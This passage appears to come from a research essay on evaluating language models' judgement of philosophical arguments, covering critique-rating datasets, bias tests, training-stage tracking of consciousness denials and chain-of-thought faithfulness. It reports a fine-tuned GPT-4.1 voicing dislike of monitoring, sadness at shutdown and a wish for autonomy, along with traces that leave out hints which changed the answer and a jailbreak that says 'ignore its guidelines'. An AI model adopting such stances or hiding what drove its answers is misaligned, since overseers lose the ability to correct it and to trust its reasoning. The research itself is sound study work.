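Without independence, the guarantee is weaker. Each premise has a 10% chance of being false. If no two of them can be false together, there is a 50% chance that one of them is false, and the conclusion is guaranteed a probability of only 0.5. In general, the guaranteed minimum is

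1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + (1 − *p*₂) + … + (1 − *p*ₙ)]

or zero if this is negative. Ten premises at 90% each guarantee nothing at all.

So a model can consistently accept the inference, answer "true" to all five premises and remain undecided about the conclusion. (One study of 74 models uses a five-premise argument against denying machine consciousness, to which the same arithmetic applies.) Yes-no answers can't show whether a model is in this position. Asking for probabilities instead can reveal real mistakes. A model that gives each of the five premises 90%, accepts that the argument is valid and gives the conclusion 30% has contradicted itself.

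### A dataset of rated critiques

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the third task. It contains 951 hand-rated critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The paper came out in July 2026, but its text dates from September 2025, so the newest models in it are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Cooper and colleagues favor rating arguments over rating conclusions because they consider it easier and less subjective. Nobody can show whether utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, is correct. But suppose Alice defends it for cases with finite amounts of well-being, and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amounts are infinite. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that Bob has raised a serious problem that hardly affects what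 Alice said. Cooper and colleagues also point out that philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments, many of which both sides consider important. But people can agree that an argument is important and disagree about how strong it is, so the ratings themselves are a better test of whether rating arguments is less subjective.

Each critique has seven ratings from 0 to 1:

| Rating | What it measures |
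|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can work out what it is arguing |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the criticism |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
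| Overall | How good it is, starting from centrality × strength |

A critique whose centrality and strength multiply to 0.25 should make someone who fully accepted the position a quarter less confident in it. The raters were often unsure how to divide the credit between centrality and strength. For example, a critique showing that a voting system fails some unimportant test can be read as a strong case on a minor point or as a weak case that the system is bad. The product is low either way, so Cooper and colleagues use only the product for scoring. A persuasive critique can still get a low rating, because the rubric gives no credit for strength to appeals to authority such as "most philosophers reject dualism".

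One position in the dataset is an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is", that is, a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique of it is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is mistaken because the premise only reports a belief, and someone who thinks that nobody has any obligations could accept it. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. In its explanation, the model described the premise as a report of a belief, but still treated it as containing a hidden "ought".

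According to another critique, the second premise already contains an "ought". If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. Both critiques have the same conclusion, that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought", but only one gives a good reason. Pairs like this are useful in any study of argument evaluation, because a model that rates both highly may be responding to the shared conclusion. Cooper and colleagues describe Opus 4's mistake as fairly typical, in that the model reached a verdict without much thought. They found that including examples in the prompt could prevent some such mistakes.

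### Scoring a model's ratings

Cooper and colleagues compare a model's ratings with a person's in two ways. The ranking loss uses only the order of the overall ratings. Take two critiques of the same position, and suppose that the person rated the first *r*₁ and the second *r*₂, with *r*₁ higher. The loss is:

- 0 if the model also rates the first higher
- (*r*₁ − *r*₂)/2 if the model rates them equally
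- *r*₁ − *r*₂ if the model rates the second higher

The score is the average penalty, taken over the pairs for each position and then over positions. Reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of only 0.02, which is sensible because such a small difference may be noise. Emery Cooper, who rated nearly all the critiques, gave the two Aunt Dahlia critiques 0 and 1, so a model that rated both 0.9 would receive a penalty of 0.5 on that pair.

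The weighted loss covers all the ratings. If Δ is the absolute difference between the model's rating and the person's, the loss is

0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.2 Δ(centrality × strength) + 0.1 Δ(clarity) + 0.1 Δ(correctness) + 0.05 Δ(dead weight) + 0.05 Δ(single issue)

When the person rates clarity below 0.5, the more detailed ratings mean little, so the loss is 0.5 Δ(overall) + 0.5 Δ(clarity). On the bad Aunt Dahlia critique, Opus 4 differed from Emery Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, and agreed with her on everything else. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

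| Model | Ranking loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 | 0.211 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.222 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.143 | 0.318 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 | 0.433 |

Random ratings have a ranking loss of 0.173, so GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance at ordering critiques. Newer and larger models generally did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, with a clearly worse weighted loss than its predecessor even though it ordered critiques at least about as well. Leniency could explain the difference, since a model that rates every critique 0.3 too high still puts them in the right order. Only a few of the best models had a lower squared error against the human raters' overall ratings than a constant guess of the average rating, which was a little over 0.3.

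Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have since made a larger version, LMCA, which is part of a Conceptual Reasoning Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, reports that LMCA has 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. LMCA's headline score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, which its creators estimate can reach at most about .85. Uniform leniency doesn't affect a correlation, so a model with a high score may still give 0.8 to critiques that experts would give 0.5.

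### Do people agree, and does reasoning help?

On 209 critiques that Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper both rated, his ratings had a weighted loss of 0.139 against her first ratings, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5. In another test, four to six people independently rated the same 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. The raters' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's distance was 0.169. Each person's own ratings count towards the group average, which lowers the human distances, but not by enough to explain why GPT-5's is larger.

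One critique in this test most directly supports the claim that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The raters disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct but largely agreed on how strong the critique was. However, this is a single case, and four of the six raters wrote the paper. A firmer test would recruit raters from opposing sides of each debate.

Cooper and colleagues accept that some subjectivity remains. Most large disagreements came from different interpretations of the texts, but views about the conclusion sometimes affected the ratings. One critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that both are equally unfree to walk. Its force depends on whether the reader shares that intuition, and its overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78.

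The authors also warn that a critique's style can reveal its quality. Models wrote about half of the critiques, and these are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the authors wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well by recognising what kind of author wrote each critique. A researcher could test this by rewriting all the critiques in one style, without changing their points, and checking whether the model's scores get worse.

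Reasoning traces did not typically improve the ratings. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, one with a trace and one without, where some pairs were the same model with a different setting. The version with the trace had a lower ranking loss in six pairs, a higher one in three and the same in one, and the differences were generally small compared with the margins of error. Their best guess is that developers train models to reason mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to philosophy. But the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the versions without a trace also wrote out some reasoning first. The comparison therefore doesn't show how models do when they have to give a rating immediately. (Whether the written reasoning determines the rating is a separate question.)

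Researchers who repeat such tests also need to set a token limit high enough for the model to finish its reasoning. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reused the dataset with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and most answers from one Qwen model ended before reaching a rating.

### Bias in judging

People often judge arguments more favourably when they like the conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, gave ten models the materials from four experiments on American political opinion. Some prompts encouraged party loyalty, for example by saying that participants would later have to justify their party affiliation. Others encouraged accuracy. Across conditions, the models' average opinions correlated weakly or moderately at best with those of people (the highest rank correlation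 was .53).

This doesn't show that the models are impartial. The cues affect people who already belong to a party, and in the main experiment the models had no assigned identity. Pate and colleagues call them "base LLMs" for that reason, though they are not base models in the usual sense. When some of the models got demographic profiles in a further test, they still failed to reproduce the human pattern.

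In two of the experiments, people and models rated arguments for and against a policy and gave their opinion on it. People's support for the policy was higher in the conditions where the arguments in favour did better (rank correlations of .79 and .90). The models' correlations were between .38 and .77 in one experiment and between .19 and .66 in the other, so argument ratings predicted opinions less well for models than for people. Part of this difference may be a statistical artefact, because if a model gives almost the same opinion in every condition, the ranking of the conditions is largely due to chance.

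Only three of the ten models answered often enough for Pate and colleagues to include them in all four experiments. For several models, the rate of missing answers depended on the condition. Pate and colleagues suspect an internal safeguard is the cause. But four of the five reasoning models had many missing answers, and in preliminary tests reasoning models often failed to answer within 1,000 tokens. The main experiment allowed them 2,000, so some answers may also be missing because models reached the limit before they finished reasoning.

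Carro and colleagues tested whether models argue better for their own measured stances. The models debated the 145 questions left after the paraphrase test, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four debaters were more persuasive when they defended their own stance. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing the debater's stance, it tended to rate the arguments against that stance as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a view one rejects takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people, though they are unsure whether this applies to models.

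A simpler explanation for the debate results is that the judge had a stance too. Haiku picked the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, across different debaters. If it usually shared the debaters' stances, a model defending its own stance was also defending the judge's, and the advantage would show only that the judge and debaters had the same stances. Carro and colleagues didn't measure Haiku's stances, so their results can't rule this out.

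Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people who had changed their minds. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion, invite objections and publicly mark replies that changed their view. Chen and colleagues took 3,016 pairs of replies to the same post, one marked and one unmarked, and asked eight models whether each reply would change the poster's view. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their Cohen's kappa was .08 to .18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

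These figures are hard to interpret without a human comparison, since another person might also struggle to predict what changed a stranger's mind. But the models also differed from people in systematic ways. Replies that used different words from the post were more likely to persuade people and less likely to persuade models. The largest reported gap, on purely emotional appeals, is less certain because it is based on only about 60 replies.

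The role in the prompt also had a large effect on the model's predictions but little effect on its accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted that about 80% of the replies would change the poster's view when it played the poster, and about 20% when it played an outside observer. Its accuracy was 54% as the poster and 53% as the observer. Neither version of the prompt tested the fourth task, because the model was judging changes in the poster's view, not in its own answers.

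### A matched design

A model that approves of most arguments for moral realism may favour realism, or it may approve of most arguments for anything. To separate these, a researcher can pair equally strong arguments for a claim P and for its denial, and add a flawed version of each:

| | Valid | Flawed |
|---|---|---|
| For moral facts | If there were no moral facts, most cultures would not condemn murder. They do condemn it. So there are moral facts. | If there were moral facts, most cultures would condemn murder. They do condemn it. So there are moral facts. |
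| Against moral facts | If there were moral facts, informed people would not still disagree about morality. They do still disagree. So there are no moral facts. | If there were no moral facts, informed people would still disagree about morality. They do still disagree. So there are no moral facts. |

The flawed versions ignore other explanations. Cultures might condemn murder because societies that tolerate it collapse, and people might disagree about morality because the facts are hard to discover.

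Suppose that, over many such pairs, a model approves 82% of the unflawed arguments for P and 46% of those for not-P:

- general leniency: (82% + 46%)/2 = 64%
- tilt towards P: 82% − 46% = 36 points

A study that used only arguments for P would have found 82% approval and couldn't have said how much of it was leniency.

The flawed versions test whether the model's verdicts depend on the reasoning. A model that approves 20% of the flawed arguments for P and 10% of those for not-P is mostly detecting the flaws, whereas one that approves 78% and 42% is judging almost entirely by the conclusion. The prompt should ask whether the conclusion must be true if the premises are. If it asks whether the argument is "good", a model could reasonably approve a flawed version, because widespread condemnation of murder, for example, may be some evidence for moral facts without proving them.

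The researcher can also keep an argument's form and replace its subject:

> If there were a fact about what caused the First World War, informed people would not still disagree about it. They still disagree, so there is no such fact.

This argument has the same form as the valid argument against moral facts, so a model that calls one valid and the other invalid has made a mistake. Its ratings of the premises may reasonably differ, because missing documents could explain why historians disagree but not why moral philosophers do. Researchers should therefore ask about validity and premises in separate conversations. They should also report refusals separately for each side, since a model that judges the arguments for P but refuses to judge those for not-P would otherwise distort the tilt.

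### Making the arguments equally strong

All 36 points count as bias only if the arguments on the two sides are equally strong. Suppose an impartial panel would approve 75% of the arguments for P and 55% of those for not-P. Then 20 of the points reflect the difference in the arguments, and the other 16 reflect the model's bias. The problem hardly arises when the model judges validity, because every valid argument deserves approval and no invalid one does. When it judges overall strength or the plausibility of premises, the researcher needs evidence that the arguments on the two sides are equally good in that respect.

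People can compare the arguments in pairs, but they may not agree. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared 180 pairs of legal arguments, each pair supporting the same side of the same case. They agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance.

Two arguments can each win half of their comparisons even if one is stronger. If one argument wins 10 of 20 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its true win rate is about 28% to 72%. With 200 wins out of 400, the interval is about 45% to 55%. The researcher should decide in advance how large a difference can still count as equal strength, then collect enough comparisons to rule out a larger one.

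Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, used a Bradley-Terry model to put arguments on a single scale. It works from the results of pairwise comparisons, much as a chess rating works from the results of games. Each argument gets a strength *s*, and the probability that argument 1 beats argument 2 is

exp(*s*₁) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂))

Two arguments of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and an argument that is stronger by 0.4 has about a 60% chance. The researcher can then pair arguments for P and not-P that have similar strengths.

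Ocampo and colleagues had language models make the comparisons, but their matched design could hide the bias under study. If the judging model favours P, it will overrate the arguments for P, so the researcher will unknowingly pair weak arguments for P with stronger ones for not-P. A second model with the same bias may then approve both sides equally and seem to have no tilt.

A panel of philosophers could have the same problem, since more of them favour moral realism than reject it. It is safer to recruit equal numbers of realists and anti-realists, average their judgements, and report how far the two groups differ. If the groups disagree sharply about which arguments are strong, researchers should report the tilt under each group's ratings.

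Researchers should present each pair of arguments in both orders. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) counts a model judge's preference only if the same argument wins both times, and separates explicit ties from cases where the winner changes with the order. A change of winner is not evidence that the arguments are equally strong, because it may only be an effect of the order. The arguments should also be similar in length and in their use of links, because both features made replies more persuasive to the models in Chen and colleagues' study.

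Even when the arguments are equally strong by these standards, a tilt can be reasonable. A model 90% confident in moral realism can't consistently give the premises of a valid argument against realism more than a 10% chance of all being true, while the premises of a valid argument for realism can have a joint probability of up to 90%. If the prompt asks whether the premises are true, the tilt may therefore reflect the model's stance on realism, but no such stance can justify a tilt in its judgements of validity.

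## Telling reasoning from trained phrasing

A model can call an argument invalid because it followed the logic, or because it has read many similar arguments that people called invalid. The verdict is the same either way, and the explanation may be too. The problem is worse for positions such as one-boxing or moral realism, because there is no agreed right answer to check them against.

### Four explanations of one answer

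Suppose a model says that it would take one box in Newcomb's problem and adds a paragraph of reasons. At least four things could explain the answer:

- Repetition: one-boxing is common in the text the model learned from, and the model continues in the same vein.
- A trained response: post-training attached a phrase or stance to this kind of question, and the model produces it without working the question through.
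- Rationalisation: something else settled the answer, and the model then wrote reasons to fit it.
- Reasoning: the model worked through the problem, and the result determined its answer.

These can overlap. Rationalisation, for instance, leaves open whether common text or post-training settled the answer.

They make different predictions about what happens when the problem changes. Put $400,000 in the clear box instead of $1,000, and leave the rest of the problem alone. People who take only the opaque box now do better on average only if the predictor is right more than 70% of the time. At 80% accuracy they average $800,000, against $600,000 for people who take both. At 60% the figures are reversed. A model that one-boxes because of the average winnings should therefore switch to two boxes at 60%, while a model that repeats the usual defence of one-boxing will probably take one box in both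 versions. (Committed two-boxers take both boxes at any accuracy, so the test says nothing about them.)

A trained response would also stay the same when the numbers change. But it should first appear during post-training, and it is likely to vary between developers and depend on cues such as the problem's name. If the model's reasons are rationalisations, its answer should stay the same when a researcher removes or alters them.

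An answer that comes from training can still be true. Claude says that it is a language model made by Anthropic because Anthropic trained it to say so, and the statement is correct. Reasoning comes from training too. Developers reward models for traces that lead to correct answers in mathematics and code, much as teachers reward students for correct proofs. Researchers can therefore judge an answer by what it depends on, regardless of where the ability came from. If a model's answer to Newcomb's problem changes with the predictor's accuracy but stays the same when the problem is renamed, it depends on the relevant features of the problem.

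### Following an answer through training

The most direct way to find a trained response is to ask a model the same question at successive stages of its training. This requires the developer to have released the intermediate versions, known as checkpoints. Šekrst did this for denials of consciousness in OLMo 2, an open model with about a billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints from pre-training and three from post-training.

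Šekrst used ten questions, such as "Are you conscious?" and "Do you have feelings?", each in five frames. Šekrst sampled 25 continuations for each question in each frame and classified them by looking for words such as "no" and "I do not". The table gives the share of denials.

| Frame | End of pre-training | Released assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| The question, after "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever" | 53.6% | 92.0% |
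| A chatbot in a story hears the question and answers | 53.6% | 35.6% |
| A report of what "the model" said when asked | 31.2% | 30.4% |
| "The sentence 'I am conscious' was generated by", for the model to complete | 10.4% | 2.4% |

Framing effects do not prove that post-training taught a model to react to certain wordings, because base models show them too. The gap between the highest and lowest frames was 43.2 points at the end of pre-training, before any post-training, and 89.6 points in the released assistant. The gap was 0.4 points before training began, reached at least 31.6 within the first billion tokens, and never fell below that again. Pythia, an older model whose training text predates the spread of chatbots, ended with a similar gap of 44.8 points. A base model continues each frame with whatever usually follows such text, which is enough to produce large differences.

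However, neither headline figure measures a framing effect in the strict sense, because the model isn't answering the same question in every frame. A model that completes the last frame with "a chatbot" is identifying where a sentence came from, without denying anything. Only the first two frames contain the same question, and the gap between them grew from 12.4 to 33.2 points. So post-training did make the model more sensitive to framing, but by much less than the headline figures suggest.

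Even the 33 points don't show that the model was reciting a phrase, because the second frame contains a claim about the model that a system with no other information about its inner life might sensibly accept. Šekrst argues that a speaker with access to its own states would reject a false claim about them. This is plausible for pain but less obvious for an abstract question about consciousness. The percentages are also rough. A "no" in a base model's free text may have nothing to do with consciousness, and one of the ten questions asks whether the model is made of parameters, so answering "no" to it is a mistake.

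Changing the prompt format gives stronger evidence. Assistants receive conversations with hidden markers, called a chat template, that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst gave the released model the same prompts as plain text, denials in the second frame fell from 92.0% to 48.8%. When the model got the question alone, claims to have the states in question rose from 8.0% to 32.4%. The gap between the two frames shrank to 12.8 points, almost exactly what it had been before post-training. The markers contain no information about consciousness, so an answer based on the question's content should not depend on them. Plain text is an unfamiliar format for a chat model, which may explain part of the change. Even in plain text, the model referred to itself as an AI about three times as often as the base model did, so training still affected its answers, but the full rate of denial seems to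 depend on the assistant format.

Šekrst also looked for the source of the wording. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close stand-in for OLMo's pre-training text, and about 2,660 times per billion in the example dialogues that began OLMo's post-training. OLMo did not pick up the denial from web pages about chatbots, contrary to Šekrst's expectation. When given "As an AI language model, I don't have" and six candidate next words at the end of pre-training, the model assigned "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%. After training on the example dialogues, "feelings" rose to 25%. The next stage, which trained the model on preferred and rejected answers, barely changed this completion but cut the share of affirmative answers to the plain questions from 25.2% to 12.4%. The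 dialogues apparently taught the model the vocabulary of denial, and the preference training made it less likely to say yes.

A model's answer to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round its training) may not reveal an opinion that training suppressed, though readers often assume it does. The released model produced denials of consciousness in 23 of 25 answers to the plain question, but claims of consciousness in 19 of 25 answers when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. The version trained only on the example dialogues produced such claims in just 3 of 25 answers to the same jailbreak. If later training had only covered up an existing "yes", the earlier version should have produced at least as many claims as the released model. It seems more likely that later training made the model better at following the prompt's instructions.

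Researchers could track a model's preference for moral realism through training in the same way. If the base model already favours realism as strongly as the assistant does, post-training isn't needed to explain the preference. If the preference first appears at a particular stage, they can search that stage's examples for its source. A model with a billion parameters reasons poorly about philosophy, though, so they would need a larger open model to learn much about reasoning.

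### Comparing developers

The largest commercial developers don't release checkpoints or training text, so outsiders have to compare finished models. Because models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, a stance found in only one developer's models is more likely to come from that developer's choices than a stance found in every developer's models.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* presents DenialBench, which compares what 115 models from more than 25 providers say about themselves, using about 40 conversations per model. In each conversation, the model names a creative writing prompt it would choose "purely for your own enjoyment" and writes the piece. It then describes the texture of its thinking during the task and rates it on 16 scales, such as "automatic" to "intentional". A grader model records whether the tested model denies having preferences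 or experiences, or hedges, in its first and last answers.

Denials appeared in 11.4% of first answers and 18.0% of final answers, but the rates varied widely between models. Kimi-K2.5 went from 2.5% in the first answer to 100% in the last, GPT-5.1 from 5% to 85%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 50%. The Qwen 3.5 models mostly gave denials in both. Shared web text alone seems unlikely to produce such differences. But developers also differ in the data they buy or generate for pre-training, so this comparison, unlike Šekrst's method, can't identify the stage at which a stance entered.

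These results fit badly with the paper's claim that the major developers train their models to deny being conscious, since 84 of the 115 models denied it in at most a quarter of conversations at either point. The prompts may have discouraged denials. The first prompt presupposes that the model can enjoy things, and the introduction to the final survey cites research on introspection in models.

DenialBench also found that models which denied having preferences at the start were much more likely to deny at the end (52% to 63% of conversations, against 10% to 16% for the others). DenialBench attributes this to the stability of the training. But both answers are in the same conversation, and a model that has just said it has no preferences will also tend to stay consistent. Giving the final survey in a fresh conversation would show how much of the link remains.

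The scoring deserves attention as well. A denial costs a model one point and a hedge costs half a point, so a model that always says it doesn't know whether it has experiences scores 50 out of 100. If nobody knows whether models have experiences, the benchmark penalises what may be the most accurate answer. (A note in the paper credits Claude as a co-author, and Claude models are among those ranked.)

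Developers' published instructions can help explain such differences. According to Šekrst, Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, includes an instruction to express uncertainty about whether Claude is conscious instead of asserting or denying it. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI similarly told models not to make confident claims either way. So when Claude says it may be conscious, its answer matches its instructions, and the first explanation to consider is that the response was trained.

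These documents state what a developer wants, which is not always what its training achieves. GPT-5.1's 85% denial rate is hard to reconcile with an instruction to avoid confident claims. Anthropic published the constitution after releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it may not explain that model's answers.

Comparing developers is more encouraging for a question like Newcomb's problem. No developer has an obvious reason to teach its models to take one box, yet strong models from both Anthropic and OpenAI choose one box. The developers are therefore unlikely to have trained that stance deliberately, although it could still come from shared training text or be a side effect of training on something else.

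### Changing the training

Training a model to make one claim about itself can also change what it says on other topics. For *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), James Chua and colleagues trained GPT-4.1, which denies being conscious or having feelings, to say that it is conscious. The new model then expressed preferences that the training examples had not mentioned. According to the summary in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), it said it disliked having its reasoning monitored, was sad about being shut down, and wanted lasting memory and more autonomy. It also said that it deserved moral consideration. It remained cooperative on practical tasks.

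This result is interesting only if the training examples did not contain the preferences. Chua explains that an answer such as "Yes, I do. I feel angry when I am shut down" would have defeated the purpose, because the model would have learned the preference from it. Training on answers the model did not write might also change its behaviour regardless of their content, but Chua reports that a comparison model trained on such answers behaved much like the original. Another control used equally short answers in the same format without the claim to be conscious. He agrees that more evidence on this point would be useful.

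Training a model to make a single claim can change its answers to many other questions. This could happen in at least two ways. A model trained to say it is conscious might infer the other answers, since many people hold that conscious beings deserve moral consideration, and a being that deserves it has grounds to object to being deleted. Or the model might follow an association, because fictional AIs that claim to be conscious also tend to fear being switched off.

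A researcher could first ask the original GPT-4.1 how people ought to treat an AI known to be conscious. If it already says that deleting such an AI would be bad, the training may have added only the premise that the model is conscious, and the rest would follow from moral views it already expressed. A more direct test for inference would be to train another copy to say that it is conscious but that nothing ever feels good or bad to it. The sadness about shutdown would then fade if it came from inference, but much of it would remain if it came from association.

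Either way, the result matters for surveys because a model's answer to what looks like an ethics question, such as whether it is wrong to delete an AI, may depend on what post-training taught the model to say about itself.

*When AI Says It Feels* describes models trained on text about autonomy, inner perception and self-preservation that made no explicit claims to be conscious. It splits "cooperative" behaviour into parts, including whether a model commits to an answer and whether it stays accurate when the user states an opinion. These parts did not change together, and the pattern varied with the starting model. Finding that one kind of behaviour survived the training is therefore weak evidence that the others did.

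Researchers can also change a model's training to test whether its judgement of arguments depends on its stated character. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* used descriptions of a cautious character, each made up of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am content with enough". The researchers trained each model to answer as it would with a description in its prompt. They also asked each model whether it would say each of 1,000 statements, half of which a risk-averse character would say. Before the training, two Gemma models gave that character's answer about 51% of the time, when always saying yes would have matched it 50% of the time. After the training, they gave it between 93% and 99% of the time, depending on the version of the description.

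The same models rated 747 critiques from the dataset by Cooper and colleagues before and after the training. Before training, the smaller model's average error was 0.355 (95% confidence interval 0.339 to 0.372) and the larger model's was 0.318 (0.301 to 0.335). After training on any of the twelve cautious descriptions, the models described themselves as cautious almost every time, but each model's average error stayed within its original confidence interval.

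This is limited good news for argument evaluation. Few of the critiques have much to do with attitudes to risk, so there was little reason to expect caution to affect the ratings. An average error can also hide changes that cancel out. For example, a model could give some critiques lower ratings, which would reduce its error on those it had overrated and increase its error on those it had underrated. The training was also not always harmless, since a control description about someone who looks after a small town's mineral collection made both models' ratings slightly worse.

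A sharper experiment would train a model to call itself a moral anti-realist and then have it judge the validity of matched arguments for and against moral facts. If the training reversed its stated position but not its verdicts, the verdicts would not depend on the position. If the verdicts reversed too, the model would be judging arguments by their conclusions.

The results on decision theory are less reassuring, because two tests suggest opposite changes in the same stance. In a multiple-choice test that left little room for reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B favoured one-boxing in 48% of its answers before the training and in 59% to 61% afterwards. In a second test of 130 questions, with a reasoning trace, its agreement with evidential decision theory, which recommends one-boxing, fell from 63% to between 48% and 57%. The second test is small enough for chance to explain part of the fall. But training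 on the mineral collector moved both results in the same directions as training on the cautious descriptions did, which suggests that the risk content was not needed. A developer can apparently shift a model's answers on Newcomb's problem without mentioning decision theory.

### Editing the reasoning trace

Rationalisation is hard to detect from outside, because a good rationalisation reads like reasoning. Where researchers can edit the reasoning trace, they can test whether the answer depends on it. Take the version of Newcomb's problem with $400,000 in the clear box and a predictor that is right 60% of the time, and suppose the model writes:

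> One box: 60% of $1,000,000 is $600,000. Both boxes: $400,000 plus 40% of $1,000,000 is $800,000. So taking both boxes pays more.

A researcher can alter this in several ways:

- Cut it short. End the trace after the first calculation and make the model answer.
- Insert an error. Change $800,000 to $500,000, delete the last sentence and let the model continue.
- Paraphrase it. Express the same steps in other words.

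If inserting an error into a line of the model's reasoning about Newcomb's problem makes it take one box, the answer depended on that line. If a faithful paraphrase of the reasoning changes the answer, the answer depended on the wording rather than the steps.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have corrected the error, which its continuation will often show. It may also have worked out the answer before writing anything, or never have used the calculation at all. Changing the predictor's accuracy helps distinguish the last two possibilities. A model that gives the right answer at both 60% and 80% without writing out its reasoning must be using the numbers internally.

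The researcher also needs to know how often the answer changes by chance. A model that gives one answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time will give different answers in 42% of pairs of runs, even if nobody changes the trace.

The first large experiments of this kind date from 2023. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut short, corrupted and paraphrased the written reasoning of an Anthropic model on eight multiple-choice tests. The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three of the tests, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

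Unlike those models, later ones have special training in reasoning. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), also from Anthropic, tested two of these later models by placing hints to the answer in the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. A trace can therefore omit something that affected the answer, even when the developer trained the model to reason in writing.

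In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) found rationalisation without planting hints. They asked models whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and gave a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself this way on about 13% of pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning trace. The two 2025 results are compatible, because a model can be very consistent about plain facts and still fail to mention a hint in its trace.

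Philosophical questions probably leave more room for rationalisation than either kind of task. A model usually can't solve a hard algebra problem without writing out the steps, so its answer has to depend on them. But it can choose moral realism without writing anything, and respectable arguments exist for either side. Huang's 2026 results on moral dilemmas are mixed on this point. More reasoning did not remove GPT-5.6-Luna's preference for affirming, but Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its maximum setting.

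In Kaiser and Enderby's study, Qwen said that "you" can notice changes in a smell, apparently because it took "you" to mean people in general. A researcher could test this by replacing "a person" with "a language model" in the reasoning trace and letting the model finish. If the answer changed to "No", the misreading had caused the original answer. If it stayed "Yes", the explanation in the trace was probably not the real one.

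The method of Arcuschin and colleagues is the easiest to adapt to surveys of philosophical positions because it doesn't require control over the model's reasoning trace. The researcher asks in one conversation whether moral realism is more plausible than anti-realism, and in another whether anti-realism is more plausible than realism. If the model says "yes" to both, citing the intuitive force of morality in the first and the extent of moral disagreement in the second, then the wording of the question determined the reasons it gave.

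### Does the hedging carry information?

Assistants often surround a philosophical position with phrases such as "this is deeply contested" or "thoughtful people disagree". These phrases may reflect real uncertainty or a habit of style. To find out which, researchers can ask the model for probabilities in separate conversations and compare them with the phrases.

A model might give moral realism a probability of 90% and compatibilism 55%, yet hedge equally in its written answers on both. Someone who read only the written answers would think the model was equally unsure about the two. If hedging reflects the model's uncertainty, the more heavily hedged items should have probabilities closer to 50%, and its forced choices on them should be more evenly split.

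Researchers should also record the conclusion and the hedging separately. "Realism seems right to me, though the question remains open" and "The question remains open, though realism seems right to me" reach the same conclusion, but a grader choosing between "realist", "anti-realist" and "undecided" may well classify them differently. One check is to delete the hedges from a sample of answers and have another grader classify them. If most of the "undecided" answers are now classified as realist, the original classifications reflected the style of the answers rather than their conclusions.

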